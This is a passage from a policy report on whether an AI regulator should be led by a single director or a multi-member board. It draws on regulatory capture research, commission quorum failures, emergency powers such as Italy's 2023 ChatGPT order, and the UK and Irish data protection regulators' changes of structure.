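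The largest gap in the evidence is between broadband use and capture. For capture to explain the finding, boards would have to give in to mobile operators more often, their decisions would have to weaken competition or investment, and fewer households would have to subscribe as a result. Income, geography and the quality of fixed lines also affect how many households subscribe. A director general might also decide faster than a board, which would help in a young and quickly changing market even if no regulator favoured the industry. Bergman and Fredén call reduced capture a "tentative explanation".

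Moss and Carpenter warn against inferring capture from an agency's design or from benefits to industry, and two well-known American cases support them. Historians long accused the Federal Radio Commission, a five-member body, of protecting established broadcasters when it refused to widen the broadcasting spectrum in 1927. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the records and found essentially no evidence of this. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. The Minerals Management Service, which had a single director, was widely cited as an example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry pressed the agency, but so did voters and elected politicians, who had given it aims that were hard to reconcile.

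### Do AI developers want the same things from a regulator?

If Bergman and Fredén are right, the best form for an AI regulator depends on whether developers would take a common position. In public they often don't. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign. Later that year Anthropic endorsed a California bill that required large developers to publish safety frameworks, whereas OpenAI had urged the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a funder of Leading the Future, a rival group that opposes much state regulation.

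However, these disputes are mostly about which laws should exist. Once a regulator is operating, developers will share an interest in quick reviews, confidential test results and modest penalties. Each developer also knows far more about its own models than anyone else does, so rivals can seldom correct a misleading claim about them, whereas a broadband company can challenge a competitor's cost figures. Even a rival that could correct the claim might keep quiet, because any stricter standard that resulted would also apply to its own next model.

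Release decisions therefore look more like mobile broadband, where having a single decision-maker was associated with better results. Standards look more like fixed broadband when they favour one business model over another. For example, a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would burden companies that publish their models for download much more than companies that keep them on their own servers. Companies that rent computing power from a competitor might also want the regulator to control the rental terms, much like the dispute over access to fixed networks.

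A regulator can counter a one-sided debate by paying independent testers to look for flaws in a developer's evidence, or by assigning some of its own staff to argue against approval. Moss and Carpenter's list of defences against capture includes such "devil's advocates" and the recruitment of varied, independent experts. These measures supply the opposing arguments that Bergman and Fredén found missing in mobile markets, and a single director can use them as easily as a board.

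### Taxi commissions and the wish for a quiet life

A regulator can help established companies even if no one lobbies it. Eckert (1973), in *On the Incentives of Regulators*, asked why cities so often restricted competition among taxis, a trade with no obvious need for a monopoly. He examined regulators' personal rewards, using data from more than thirty US cities. In some cities, a permanent agency of career officials, such as the police department, regulated taxis. Others had a commission whose unpaid members served limited terms.

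Career officials can hope for higher salaries and bigger departments if there is more to regulate, so Eckert expected them to tolerate many taxi companies. Unpaid commissioners gain nothing from extra work and have reason to keep the job simple, most easily by dealing with fewer companies. The data fitted this account. Commissions were more likely to grant one company a monopoly, reserve taxi stands for particular companies, impose uniform fares and forbid drivers to lease cabs. All of these policies reduced the number of parties the commissioners had to deal with.

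The differences were statistically significant, but only six of the cities with usable data had commissions, and it wasn't always clear which group a regulator belonged to. The two groups also differed in pay, tenure and career prospects, not just in the number of decision-makers. Eckert's results have little bearing on a full-time, salaried commission and are more relevant to a governing board whose part-time members meet once a month. Such a board could come to prefer rules that only a few large AI developers can follow, simply because a few large developers are easier to supervise.

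### Does a dissenting member expose capture?

Some American legal scholars recommend single-director agencies as the default, partly because they suspect that industry captures commissions more easily. A director who favours an industry takes the blame alone, while commissioners can spread it among themselves. The same scholars think others greatly overrate dissents as a warning to Congress and the courts, and overlook how political polarisation affects how commissions work. Their argument is based on incentives, and no study of capture has confirmed it across agencies.

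Both camps may be partly right, since simple arithmetic suggests that a board is harder for an industry to control but easier for it to enter. Suppose each appointee has a 20% chance of being too close to the industry, independently of the others. A single-head agency then has a 20% chance of being led by such a person. On a five-member board, the chance that such people form a majority is only 5.8%, but the chance that at least one has a seat is 67%. One friendly member can't approve a model alone, but can read confidential files, argue for delay and warn companies about what the board is planning. If the same president or minister chooses all five members, the appointments are not independent, and the chance of a captured majority rises towards 20%.

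Defenders of commissions reply that if industry captures some members, the others will notice and tell the public. This is an advantage over a single-head agency, provided that someone outside the commission reads the dissent and has the power to respond.

But dissents don't reliably work against industry. The two Republicans who dissented from the FTC's noncompete ban took the position many employers favoured, though they may well have been right about the law. A dissent draws attention to whatever the minority objects to, which can be strictness as easily as leniency. A commission whose members all come from one party may produce few dissents of either kind.

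### A former Meta lobbyist at Ireland's data protection regulator

Ireland recently appointed someone with an industry background to a regulator with several leaders. Its Data Protection Commission is the lead European supervisor for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The commission had a single head until two commissioners took over in February 2024, and in September 2025 the government chose Niamh Sweeney as the third. The Department of Justice's *Minister Jim O’Callaghan announces appointment of a third Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025) attributes the extra post to the regulator's growth and new duties, including some under the EU's AI Act. Sweeney had been a journalist and a government adviser before she worked on public policy for Facebook and then WhatsApp, both owned by Meta. She later worked for the payments company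 Stripe and a London advisory firm.

Some 40 civil society groups and privacy campaigners quickly wrote to the government to object. ECPMF's *Open letter recent appointment of third commissioner at the Data Protection Commission* demands a new selection process and an independent review of the old one. In October the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that Ireland had no adequate safeguards for independence and impartiality. The Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025) reports that the council also objected to the lack of technical experts on the selection panel. A rival candidate had already complained that one panel member used to work as a lawyer for big technology interests, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*.

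The Department of Justice replied that it was fully satisfied with the process. A European Commission spokesperson said the Commission had no power to act on such appointments, according to RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disputed this. RTÉ reported that the council later announced that the Commission had asked Ireland for more information about the appointment, then accepted that it had misread a letter about a different complaint.

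Sweeney answered her critics at a conference in Washington in 2026, calling a certain amount of scrutiny appropriate and arguing that her experience complements that of her colleagues (Bracy, 2026, *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*). The three commissioners had agreed on her first day that she would take no part in decisions on Meta or Stripe, or related matters, that arose while she worked at the company concerned (2015 to 2021 for Meta and 2021 to 2022 for Stripe).

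None of this is evidence that Sweeney has favoured a former employer. The regulator's record does not clearly show capture either. It has collected only about €20 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it has imposed, which could suggest leniency, but Sweeney says that Irish courts must confirm a fine before the regulator can collect it, and that 13 of its 15 large completed investigations are in litigation. Suspicions that Ireland treats technology companies gently because they matter so much to its economy also predate the three-member structure.

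An industry background is a poor guide to someone's loyalties. Ireland chose another technology executive, Sinéad McSweeney, for a different regulatory post in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State’s next online safety commissioner* (2026). She had taken Twitter to the High Court and settled the case in 2022.

A commissioner on a board can clearly step aside from a case more easily than a single director can. When Sweeney leaves a case, two colleagues with the same legal powers can decide it. A single director with the same history would have to hand the case to a subordinate, who might hesitate to anger the boss's former employer. But the dates in the commissioners' arrangement appear to leave Sweeney free to decide cases about Meta's more recent conduct, and general guidance can affect Meta as much as a ruling against it. The three commissioners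 also agreed on these terms among themselves. A statute for an AI regulator could set the terms in advance, including how long members must avoid cases about a former employer and who decides in their place. For a single-head agency, the statute would have to name a deputy whom the director cannot overrule or dismiss.

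## Which form acts faster, and what happens when seats are empty?

A board can still decide a case when one member steps aside, but if it loses too many members it can't decide anything until it gets new ones. The common view that a single head is faster than a board combines three claims: that an agency with a single head finishes ordinary rules and cases sooner, copes better when people leave, and reacts sooner in an emergency. There is little good evidence on ordinary work, a great deal on vacancies, and a few cases that show how boards have handled emergencies.

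### Routine rules and cases

Few studies measure how long each form takes to finish a rule or a case, and other differences between agencies would distort most such comparisons. A board adds steps because each member's office reads the draft and may bargain over the wording. In the US, the open-meeting law also means that commission members often negotiate through their staff or vote on paper. However, most single-head agencies had to submit important rules for White House review, which could take 90 days or more, while independent commissions were exempt until an executive order extended the review to them in February 2025. A comparison of rules issued before then would therefore measure the effect of White House review as well as the effect of the number of leaders.

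Speed also varies widely within one agency. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, the CFPB's single director finished the main mortgage rule in January 2013, just before the statutory deadline. The act also required the bureau to collect data on small-business loans, but it finished that rule only in March 2023, after campaigners sued over the delay. The SEC, a commission, took until October 2022 to adopt the act's requirement that companies reclaim executives' bonuses when their accounts turn out to be wrong. Changes in political priorities explain such delays better than the time five commissioners need to vote.

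Merger control looks like a fairer test because the law sets deadlines and the work is similar from case to case. In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which has a single head, apply the same merger law with the same deadlines. But they divide industries between them, so a difference in speed could come from the mergers each one reviews.

A board can act quickly. India's competition commission has up to 210 days to review a merger and needs three members to decide, yet its approvals took 17 to 18 business days on average, according to a source in Livemint's *Deals worth ₹10,000 crore stall as CCI awaits quorum* (2023). Staff do most of the analysis before the members meet. In Blinder and Morgan's experiments, groups took more time than individuals to decide but did not need more data. If the evidence takes months to gather, an extra week of board discussion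 matters little.

### How US commissions lose their quorums

Vacancies can stop a board from acting for far longer than discussion can. In *Commission Quorums*, Bednar and Phillips (2026) collected the quorum and voting rules of 76 US commissions with three to 27 members, and found that recusals occasionally leave a commission without a quorum for a single case. The FTC used to need three of its five members for a quorum, but its chair was recused so often that in 2005 the agency lowered the requirement to a majority of the members in office and not recused.

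Empty seats cause longer gaps. Terms expire, members leave for other jobs or resign after an election, and presidents dismiss them. The president must then nominate a replacement, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. Presidents take longer to nominate commissioners than leaders of single-head agencies, and those nominations fail more often. Sometimes the delay is deliberate, as when President Trump, in his first term, wanted to abolish the board that investigates chemical accidents and refused to nominate members who would have restored its quorum.

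Bednar and Phillips list 15 commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and 7 October 2025. The immediate cause was dismissal at eight, resignation at three and an expired term at three. The fifteenth, a body for licensing insurance agents across state lines, has never had any members. The better-known commissions include the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination, the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Election Commission. The Federal Communications Commission is also on the list, but it regained its quorum within weeks, when a third member joined in June 2025. The commission that hears employers' challenges to workplace safety penalties had lacked a quorum since April 2023, before Trump returned to office.

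How much a vacancy impairs a board depends on how its statute defines a quorum. Of the 76 statutes, 35 have no quorum rule. Another 28 require a fixed number of members, however many seats are empty. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has five seats and needs three members, so it lost its quorum when Trump dismissed two of its four sitting members. Four statutes count only the members in office, so the quorum shrinks as people leave. Eight require "a majority" without making clear whether empty seats count, and one has a special temporary rule.

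Where the statute sets no quorum rule, commissions usually write their own, and they tend to choose lenient ones. Nine of the 35 set the quorum at a majority of members in office, and only six at a fixed number. Bednar and Phillips found no quorum rule at 12. Federal appeals courts have generally allowed agencies to set their own quorum rules. Under the most lenient rules, a single remaining member can act for the whole commission. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, has a rule of this kind and fell from five members to one in 2025.

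The Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears civil servants' appeals, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 because the Senate delayed confirming nominees of both Trump and Biden. Administrative judges continued to issue first decisions, but anyone who asked the board to review one had to wait, and the backlog reached about 3,800 cases. A federal appeals court still refused to let employees skip the board and sue, calling the missing quorum a "temporary circumstance". The board lost its quorum again in March 2025, just as the government was dismissing thousands of employees.

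A commission of this kind does harm when empty seats keep it from acting. An employer that wants to delay a ruling on unfair labour practices gains when the labour board's seats are empty, especially since federal law blocks workers from bringing the same claims under state law. A frontier AI developer would similarly gain if its regulator could not issue rules while federal law prevented states from issuing their own.

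### Ways to limit the damage

Statutes and agency rules contain several devices for keeping a depleted commission at work:

| Device | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Holdover term | A member stays on after their term expires until a successor arrives. 58 of the 76 statutes allow this, 25 of them only for a limited time. | No help after a resignation or dismissal |
| Reduced quorum | The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally needs three members, but if only two remain they can act for six months. | The Senate may take longer than six months |
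| Substitute members | If the Export-Import Bank loses its quorum, a temporary board made up mostly of people who hold other government posts can meet. | Most of the substitutes answer to the president |
| Delegation to staff | Staff use powers that the commission gave them while it had a quorum. 33 commissions have explicit provisions for this. | Staff usually cannot issue new rules |
| Deadline for filling seats | The president must nominate someone within a set time. Four commissions have such a rule. | Nobody can enforce it |

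*Counts and examples from Bednar and Phillips.*

The Supreme Court limited delegation in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010). The National Labor Relations Board has five seats and needs three members to act. At the end of 2007, with its membership about to fall to two, it delegated its powers to a group of three. The third member then left, and the other two decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months. The Court ruled that the two had no authority to decide those cases, but it did not question earlier delegations to staff. Lower courts have since let the board's staff keep using powers it had already delegated to them.

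Bednar and Phillips oppose letting staff or a lone member issue rules, because Congress created commissions so that people with different views would deliberate. They would prefer that members stay past the end of their terms only if leaving would break the quorum, as members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board do. They also recommend letting people with cases before a commission go straight to court when it can't act.

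Neither proposal stops a president from dismissing members. Bednar and Phillips argued that a president should not be able to dismiss a commissioner if doing so would leave the commission without a quorum, because the Constitution requires the president to see that the laws are carried out. After *Slaughter*, courts are unlikely to accept this argument. Phillips has therefore proposed in The Bulwark that a commission should be able to act only when members of both parties hold seats. Dismissing the other party's members would then disable the agency. Like a four-vote requirement, this would deter only a president who wants the agency to act.

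### Mergers on hold in India and Brazil

Other countries' competition authorities have lost quorums without any dismissals. The chair of India's competition commission, Ashok Kumar Gupta, retired on 25 October 2022 at the end of his term. Two members remained, one short of the quorum, and merger approvals stopped. By mid-January, deals worth more than ₹10,000 crore (about $1.2 billion) were awaiting approval. One was a global merger that 11 other jurisdictions had already approved, according to Business Standard's *Govt exploring legal options on pending CCI approval of 16 mergers*.

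The government could have ended the problem by appointing a chair. It had finished the selection process, but a cabinet committee had not yet given its approval. The two members turned instead to the doctrine of necessity, which lets an official body act outside its normal rules when nobody else can decide. Business Standard reported that the attorney general had given the government a favourable opinion. On 9 February 2023, after three and a half months, the commission cleared six mergers. Another 14 were still waiting, according to *CCI invokes doctrine of necessity to bypass the quorum* (Chitravanshi 2023). A new chair did not take office until May.

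Some lawyers feared that rivals would challenge the approvals in court. The Delhi High Court eased this worry in April 2023, though its case concerned a complaint rather than an approval. A group of Indian start-ups wanted the commission to hear its complaint about Google's app store, and the court held that a vacancy does not invalidate the commission's adjudicatory proceedings, according to the Indian law firm JSA (2023).

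The General Superintendence of Brazil's competition authority, CADE, is a staff body under one official that clears simple mergers. A seven-member tribunal decides the difficult ones and needs at least four members to meet. The tribunal lost its quorum on 17 July 2019. Critics accused President Jair Bolsonaro, who had the power to nominate new members, of using the seats to bargain for senators' support for his son's nomination to another post. More than 70 mergers were on hold, according to lawyers cited in BloombergQuint's *Antitrust body paralyzed by Bolsonaro's flip-flops on appointees*.

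The superintendence could still clear simple mergers, but delegating these decisions to staff was of little use while each one depended on a tribunal that could not meet. A staff clearance becomes final only after 15 days, during which the tribunal can take up the case, and those days did not count while the tribunal had no quorum. A fourth member took office on 7 October and the count started again the next day, according to CADE (2019). Companies whose mergers the staff had cleared during the gap could complete them only from 23 October, as Competition Policy International's *Brazil CADE names new commissioner* explains.

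Brazil did not fix the underlying problem, and the tribunal lost its quorum again from early November to late December 2023, when several terms ended close together. The Brazilian law firm Lefosse (2023) attributes the suspension of deadlines to the competition statute.

India's statute has the opposite default: a merger counts as approved if the commission misses its deadline. If vacancies kept the commission from deciding for long enough, a harmful merger could go through without any decision. Brazil's rule protects the public from this but disadvantages companies with harmless mergers. A law that required approval for new AI models would have to choose between the same two defaults. A developer would benefit from vacancies if a missed deadline meant approval, but a government could stop all releases by leaving seats vacant if it meant refusal.

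### The credit union regulator with one member

The three-member board of the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises US credit unions, which are customer-owned banks, and insures their deposits. In April 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats on the board, Todd Harper and Tanya Otsuka, leaving only the chair, Kyle Hauptman. Hauptman told staff that one member is a quorum when there are no others, according to RegReport's *Credit union regulator leader asserts he can lead agency alone* (2025). The agency cited a precedent from 2001 and 2002, when Dennis Dollar was its only board member.

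The NCUA's statute makes a majority of the board a quorum but doesn't settle whether empty seats count. Harper and Otsuka, the Democratic members Trump fired, argue that a quorum always requires two members. A judge ruled their dismissal illegal in July 2025, and they took part in a board meeting on 24 July (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Reinstated Democratic NCUA board members fired by Trump return to work*, 2025). A court soon suspended their reinstatement, leaving Hauptman as the only member again. At a meeting that September, he said the board might one day have zero, two or three members (CU Times, 2025).

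The agency kept operating and went beyond routine business. By June 2026 it was trying to roll back 31 rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that doing this without a quorum could threaten the stability and legitimacy of the credit union system (Williams, 2026, *Warren says NCUA deregulation weakens credit unions*). A credit union that relies on the repeal of these rules takes a risk, because a court could later decide that one person had no power to repeal them. Phillips and Bednar, in *Litigators Urged to Challenge Potentially Inquorate Agencies*, encourage people who are already suing agencies that may lack a quorum to add this argument.

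The NCUA board briefly had no members in August 2026. The gap ended when Trump's nominee, Crews, took office and became chair, according to Law360's *NCUA No Longer Leaderless As Crews Sworn In, Named Chair*. For most of the preceding 16 months, the NCUA had in effect been a single-head regulator. It could decide without a vote, but it lacked the clear legal authority of an agency that Congress had designed for one director, and nobody could name an acting member when the last member left.

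### When a single head leaves

On a simple calculation, boards should cope better with vacancies than single-head agencies. If each seat is empty 20% of the time, independently of the others, a single-head agency would have no leader 20% of the time. A five-member board that needs three members for a quorum would lack one 5.8% of the time, and a three-member board that needs two would lack one 10.4% of the time.

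In practice, US single-head agencies do better than this because the Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets the president name an acting head. It rarely allows an acting commissioner. Board vacancies can also share a cause, since one president can dismiss several members in a day and the same Senate can block all their successors. US commissions stop working so often largely because the law rarely provides substitutes for missing members, and Congress could change that while keeping a board.

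Acting heads can serve for a long time. Edward DeMarco ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency as acting director for more than four years, from 2009 to early 2014, and made major decisions about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Acting service is usually limited to 210 days, with exceptions that include time when the Senate is considering a nominee. But Bednar and Phillips cite research finding that agencies tend to perform worse during leadership vacancies. An acting head may also owe the post entirely to the president.

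The law also has to make clear who takes over. When Richard Cordray left the CFPB in November 2017, he had just made Leandra English deputy director, and under the bureau's statute the deputy stands in for an absent director. Trump named Mick Mulvaney acting director under the general vacancies law, and the following Monday both claimed to be in charge. The next day a judge refused to block Mulvaney, and English dropped her lawsuit in 2018, so the confusion was brief. The effects lasted longer at the Bureau of Land Management, where a judge ruled in September 2020 that William Perry Pendley had unlawfully led the agency for 424 days, and a month later struck down three of its land-use plans.

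Incapacity is harder to handle than a vacancy because somebody has to establish that the head can no longer do the job. A board can outvote a seriously ill member or meet without them. In a single-head agency, the deputy would have to take over from a superior who might object. The statute should therefore set out who can declare the head unable to serve. It should also name a deputy in advance, since even a healthy head can leave mid-term, as the UK Information Commissioner did by resigning in 2026.

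### Three Mile Island and emergency powers for a chair

The case for having one person decide is strongest in an emergency. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated the plant's safety. Two days later, NRC staff in Washington misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. The commissioners had little reliable information from the plant when they discussed what to tell the governor, and their chair, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and the governor to blind men staggering around. President Carter then sent a senior NRC official, Harold Denton, to the site as his personal representative, and Denton became the main source of advice and public information.

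Carter also appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report of October 1979 recommended replacing the five-member NRC with a new agency run by a single administrator. The administrator would serve a long term that did not coincide with the president's, but the president could dismiss them at any time. A separate committee of up to 15 people would monitor the agency's work. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also favoured a single administrator.

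The accident supports that recommendation less strongly than it first appears to. Poor communications and confusion over responsibilities hampered the NRC. A single administrator would have received the same misleading reading and, with nobody to consult, might have ordered an unnecessary evacuation sooner. The inquiry's criticism went well beyond the number of commissioners, as it found that the agency had come to assume that nuclear plants were safe enough.

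Carter kept the commission but changed who acts in a crisis. Under Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980, which took effect that October, the chair alone holds the commission's powers in an emergency concerning a particular plant or particular nuclear materials. The chair can declare the emergency, issue orders and advise the public, or delegate these powers to another commissioner or to staff. The chair must follow the commission's general policies, keep colleagues informed as far as conditions allow and give them a full report afterwards. The full five-member commission still sets policy, makes rules and issues formal decisions on cases.

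The plan doesn't require the other commissioners to approve the chair's actions, and this led to a dispute in 2011. The chair, Gregory Jaczko, used emergency powers to direct the NRC's response to the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan. Critics questioned whether the powers covered a foreign plant, since the plan refers to facilities and materials that the NRC licenses or regulates. They also complained that he hadn't clearly declared he was using them. Congress later required the chair to notify the other commissioners within a day of starting to use the powers.

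### How Italy restricted ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used a similar arrangement against an AI company. It has a board of four, but its internal rules let the president decide alone when a matter is too urgent to wait for a meeting. The decision lapses unless the board confirms it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023).

On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected, among other things, that OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it had collected and did not check users' ages. A ChatGPT data breach ten days earlier had exposed conversations and payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

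| Date in 2023 | What happened | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Stanzione signs the order alone | 0 |
| 31 March | The Garante announces it, with immediate effect | 1 |
| 5 April | The board meets OpenAI's managers by video | 6 |
| 8 April | The board ratifies the order at a special meeting | 9 |
| 11 April | The board sets conditions for lifting it | 12 |
| 28 April | ChatGPT becomes available in Italy again | 29 |

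Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records the ratification and the conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven requirements by 30 April, including a notice about how it uses personal data, a way for people to object and an age check for users. Two more, a plan for stronger age verification and a public information campaign, had later deadlines. Within two weeks, the board had approved its president's ban and turned it into a list of changes that OpenAI could make.

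The rest of the case moved at an ordinary pace, and the Garante reached its final decision on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the urgent order (Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024)). The regulator had acted in a day when one person could sign, but the final decision required an investigation. A single head would have saved little of the 19 months, because most of that time was not spent waiting for four people to vote.

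The lawyer Carlo Blengino, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian mailing list, questioned whether the first step had been so urgent, noting that the Garante had given no reason why the president couldn't wait for the board. The timing partly supports him, because the breach was already ten days old and the problems with notices and age checks were older. Four people can usually join a video call within a day, so a statute could give a chair emergency powers over AI models but require the board to confirm each order within a few days instead of a month.

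## Why have regulators switched from one form to the other?

A few regulators have switched between the two forms, or have replaced one kind of board with another. Studying these changes avoids some of the problems of comparing different agencies. But governments often make them after a scandal or failure, and change the regulator's powers, budget and people at the same time.

### From Information Commissioner to Information Commission

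Britain created its data protection regulator in 1984 as a corporation sole, so one official held all of its legal powers for 42 years. By 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had more than a thousand staff and a management board of executives and outsiders. The Commissioner had chosen to set up the board and chaired it, according to the ICO's *Decision making structure*. The board resembled a governing board, with eleven members and a quorum of six under the ICO's *Management Board governance arrangements* (2026). But it could only advise, as its senior independent director, Nicola Wood, acknowledged in her *Senior Independent Director's report*, so the regulator would have kept all its legal powers even if the board had lost its quorum.

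The government proposed a board with real powers in 2021. It argued that a lone Commissioner's decisions may get too little challenge, that the office had grown far beyond its original size, and that most British regulators already had boards. Denham, then the Commissioner, welcomed the idea in *Response to DCMS consultation*. Other respondents were divided. Some feared for the regulator's independence, and others saw nothing wrong with the existing form. The government replied that spreading the powers among several people should make the regulator more independent. It based its case mainly on good practice elsewhere, not on any bad decision by a Commissioner.

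Two Conservative bills that would have replaced the regulator's single head with a board failed to become law before the 2024 election. Labour then included the change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The official *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) presents it as a way to increase "diversity and resilience in decision making". The Conservative plan would also have let ministers publish priorities for the regulator to take into account, which most consultation respondents had opposed as a threat to its independence, but Labour left that power out. A government can therefore decide whether to create a board separately from whether to give ministers more influence over the regulator.

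The minister in charge misdescribed the legal effect of replacing a single Information Commissioner with a multi-member body. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision)* (2026) records a debate on 4 March 2026 in which an MP asked whether the Commissioner's personal responsibility would grow or shrink. The minister, Ian Murray, said it would stay the same because the head of the new body would have exactly the same role. He formally corrected this answer a week later, as Parallel Parliament's *Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) shows. A Commissioner could fine a company on their own authority, whereas the chair of the new body, who keeps the title of Information Commissioner, shares decisions with the other members.

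### A Commissioner under investigation

John Edwards became Commissioner in January 2022. He expected to chair the new body until his term ended in late 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner John Edwards resigns with immediate effect after workplace investigation* (2026). On 26 February 2026 he stepped back from his duties while an outside investigator examined his conduct. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chief Executive Officer, relating to ICO Governance* (2026) quotes a letter in which the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, explained the arrangement to MPs. Edwards would stay out of the office, not represent the ICO in public, and have contact only with Arnold and his own private office. But he remained Commissioner and was available for decisions that required him.

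Most work continued under a scheme of delegation, a document through which the Commissioner passes powers to senior staff. Edwards had last approved it in July 2025. The Commissioner can't delegate every power, but the Data Protection Act 2018 gives the remaining powers to the deputy commissioners if the Commissioner is unable to act or the post is vacant. The scheme assigned those powers to Arnold, who was both a deputy commissioner and chief executive. On 10 June the ICO (2026) announced that the investigator had found a case to answer and that Edwards was now temporarily unable to act. He resigned on 19 June. *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first* (Stan, 2026) reports that no Commissioner had resigned before.

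| Period in 2026 | Who could use the powers that the Commissioner cannot delegate |
|---|---|
| 26 February to 10 June | Edwards, who had stepped back but was still Commissioner |
| 10 to 19 June | Arnold, because Edwards was unable to act |
| 19 June to 30 September | Arnold, because the post was vacant |
| From 30 September | The members of the Information Commission, collectively |

*Dates from the ICO and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.*

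Edwards admitted to inappropriate attempts at humour that had caused offence, but disagreed with how the investigation had been run. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, thought he was playing down what had happened. She wrote that she had seen evidence of vulgar and highly sexualised language towards staff, in a letter quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Secretary of State, re* (2026). Nandy told Parliament in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* (2026) that the investigation had upheld multiple allegations.

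With the delegation in place, somebody could lawfully use each of the regulator's powers throughout those seven months, whereas a commission without a quorum would have had to stop. But the arrangement depended on Edwards's cooperation. For 104 days, only he could use the reserved powers, even though the office was keeping him away from its staff. He was a Crown appointee and not an employee, so neither Arnold nor the advisory board could suspend him. The monarch can remove a Commissioner only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it.

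Wood argues that the new structure will make it easier to act swiftly to protect staff in such a case. She is probably right about the regulator's work, because the other members already hold the powers and a chair under investigation can stay away without anyone having to declare the chair unable to act. Removing a chair may be no quicker, because the 2025 Act gives the chair much the same protection from dismissal as the Commissioner had. That protection, rather than having a single leader, caused this part of the problem.

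### The new board's first weeks

The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, with a board of seven non-executive members and Arnold as interim chief executive, but no chair. The seven have initial three-year terms and earn £25,000 a year (Markson, 2026, *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs*). They include a former deputy chair of the communications regulator Ofcom, a former senior civil servant, a former IBM executive and a former intellectual property lawyer. The trade publication Decision Marketing complained that all but one appeared to have virtually no experience of data protection.

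The government got the variety of backgrounds it wanted, but these part-time members will have to rely on staff for most technical knowledge. All seven started on the same day, so unless ministers vary the lengths of later terms, one minister could replace every non-executive board member in 2029.

Edwards's resignation left the board without its intended chair. *UK privacy watchdog's rebuild and Data Act oversight hampered by chief's exit* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the head of the parliamentary committee overseeing the ICO wanted the government to fill the post quickly. Applications closed on 19 August. The post was still empty on 26 November, when DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) listed the board as seven non-executives and an interim chief executive.

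Karon Monaghan, a barrister who specialises in employment and equality law, is conducting the review launched that day. She will examine how staff raise concerns and how the organisation responds, how its leadership and governance work in practice, and how it deals with its sponsoring department. She won't reopen the findings about Edwards or judge other individuals. Her report is due in the first quarter of 2027. It could be the first independent account of how the corporation sole worked from the inside, though staff will take part voluntarily and many of the events concern one person's behaviour.

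Nobody can yet judge the results of the new form. By early December 2026 the Commission was less than ten weeks old and still working on investigations that began under a Commissioner. Later comparisons will be difficult because the same Act changed much else. It gave the regulator a new principal objective and required it to consider innovation and competition. It also gave the regulator more time to issue fines, and powers to make people attend interviews and to make a company pay for an expert report on its own practices. Responsibility for the regulator then moved from one government department to another. If the Commission fines more companies in 2027, the cause could be either its new powers or its new board.

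The Act requires the regulator to publish a yearly report on its investigations, including how long they took. That should help researchers follow the Commission over time, but figures for the years under a single Commissioner will be less consistent.

When Britain privatised its utilities in the 1980s and 1990s, it put each industry under a director general who held the powers personally. Critics complained that policy depended too much on one official's personality and that companies couldn't predict what a successor would do. Between 2000 and 2006, governments replaced the single heads for energy, competition, telecoms, rail and water with boards. These earlier switches, like the latest one, are hard to evaluate because other changes happened at the same time. The telecoms regulator, for example, was merged with four others to form Ofcom, which also took over broadcasting. By 2021 the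 ICO was one of the few large British regulators still under one person, so ministers could present a board as the normal form and had little need to show that it worked better.

### Ireland adds commissioners

Ireland moved its data protection regulator from a single head to multiple commissioners without passing a new law. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows between one and three commissioners, but until 2024 there was only one, Helen Dixon. In July 2022 the government decided to appoint two more, citing the regulator's growing workload and the complexity of its investigations. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had also called for more commissioners, because it thought the regulator was too slow to act against large technology companies.

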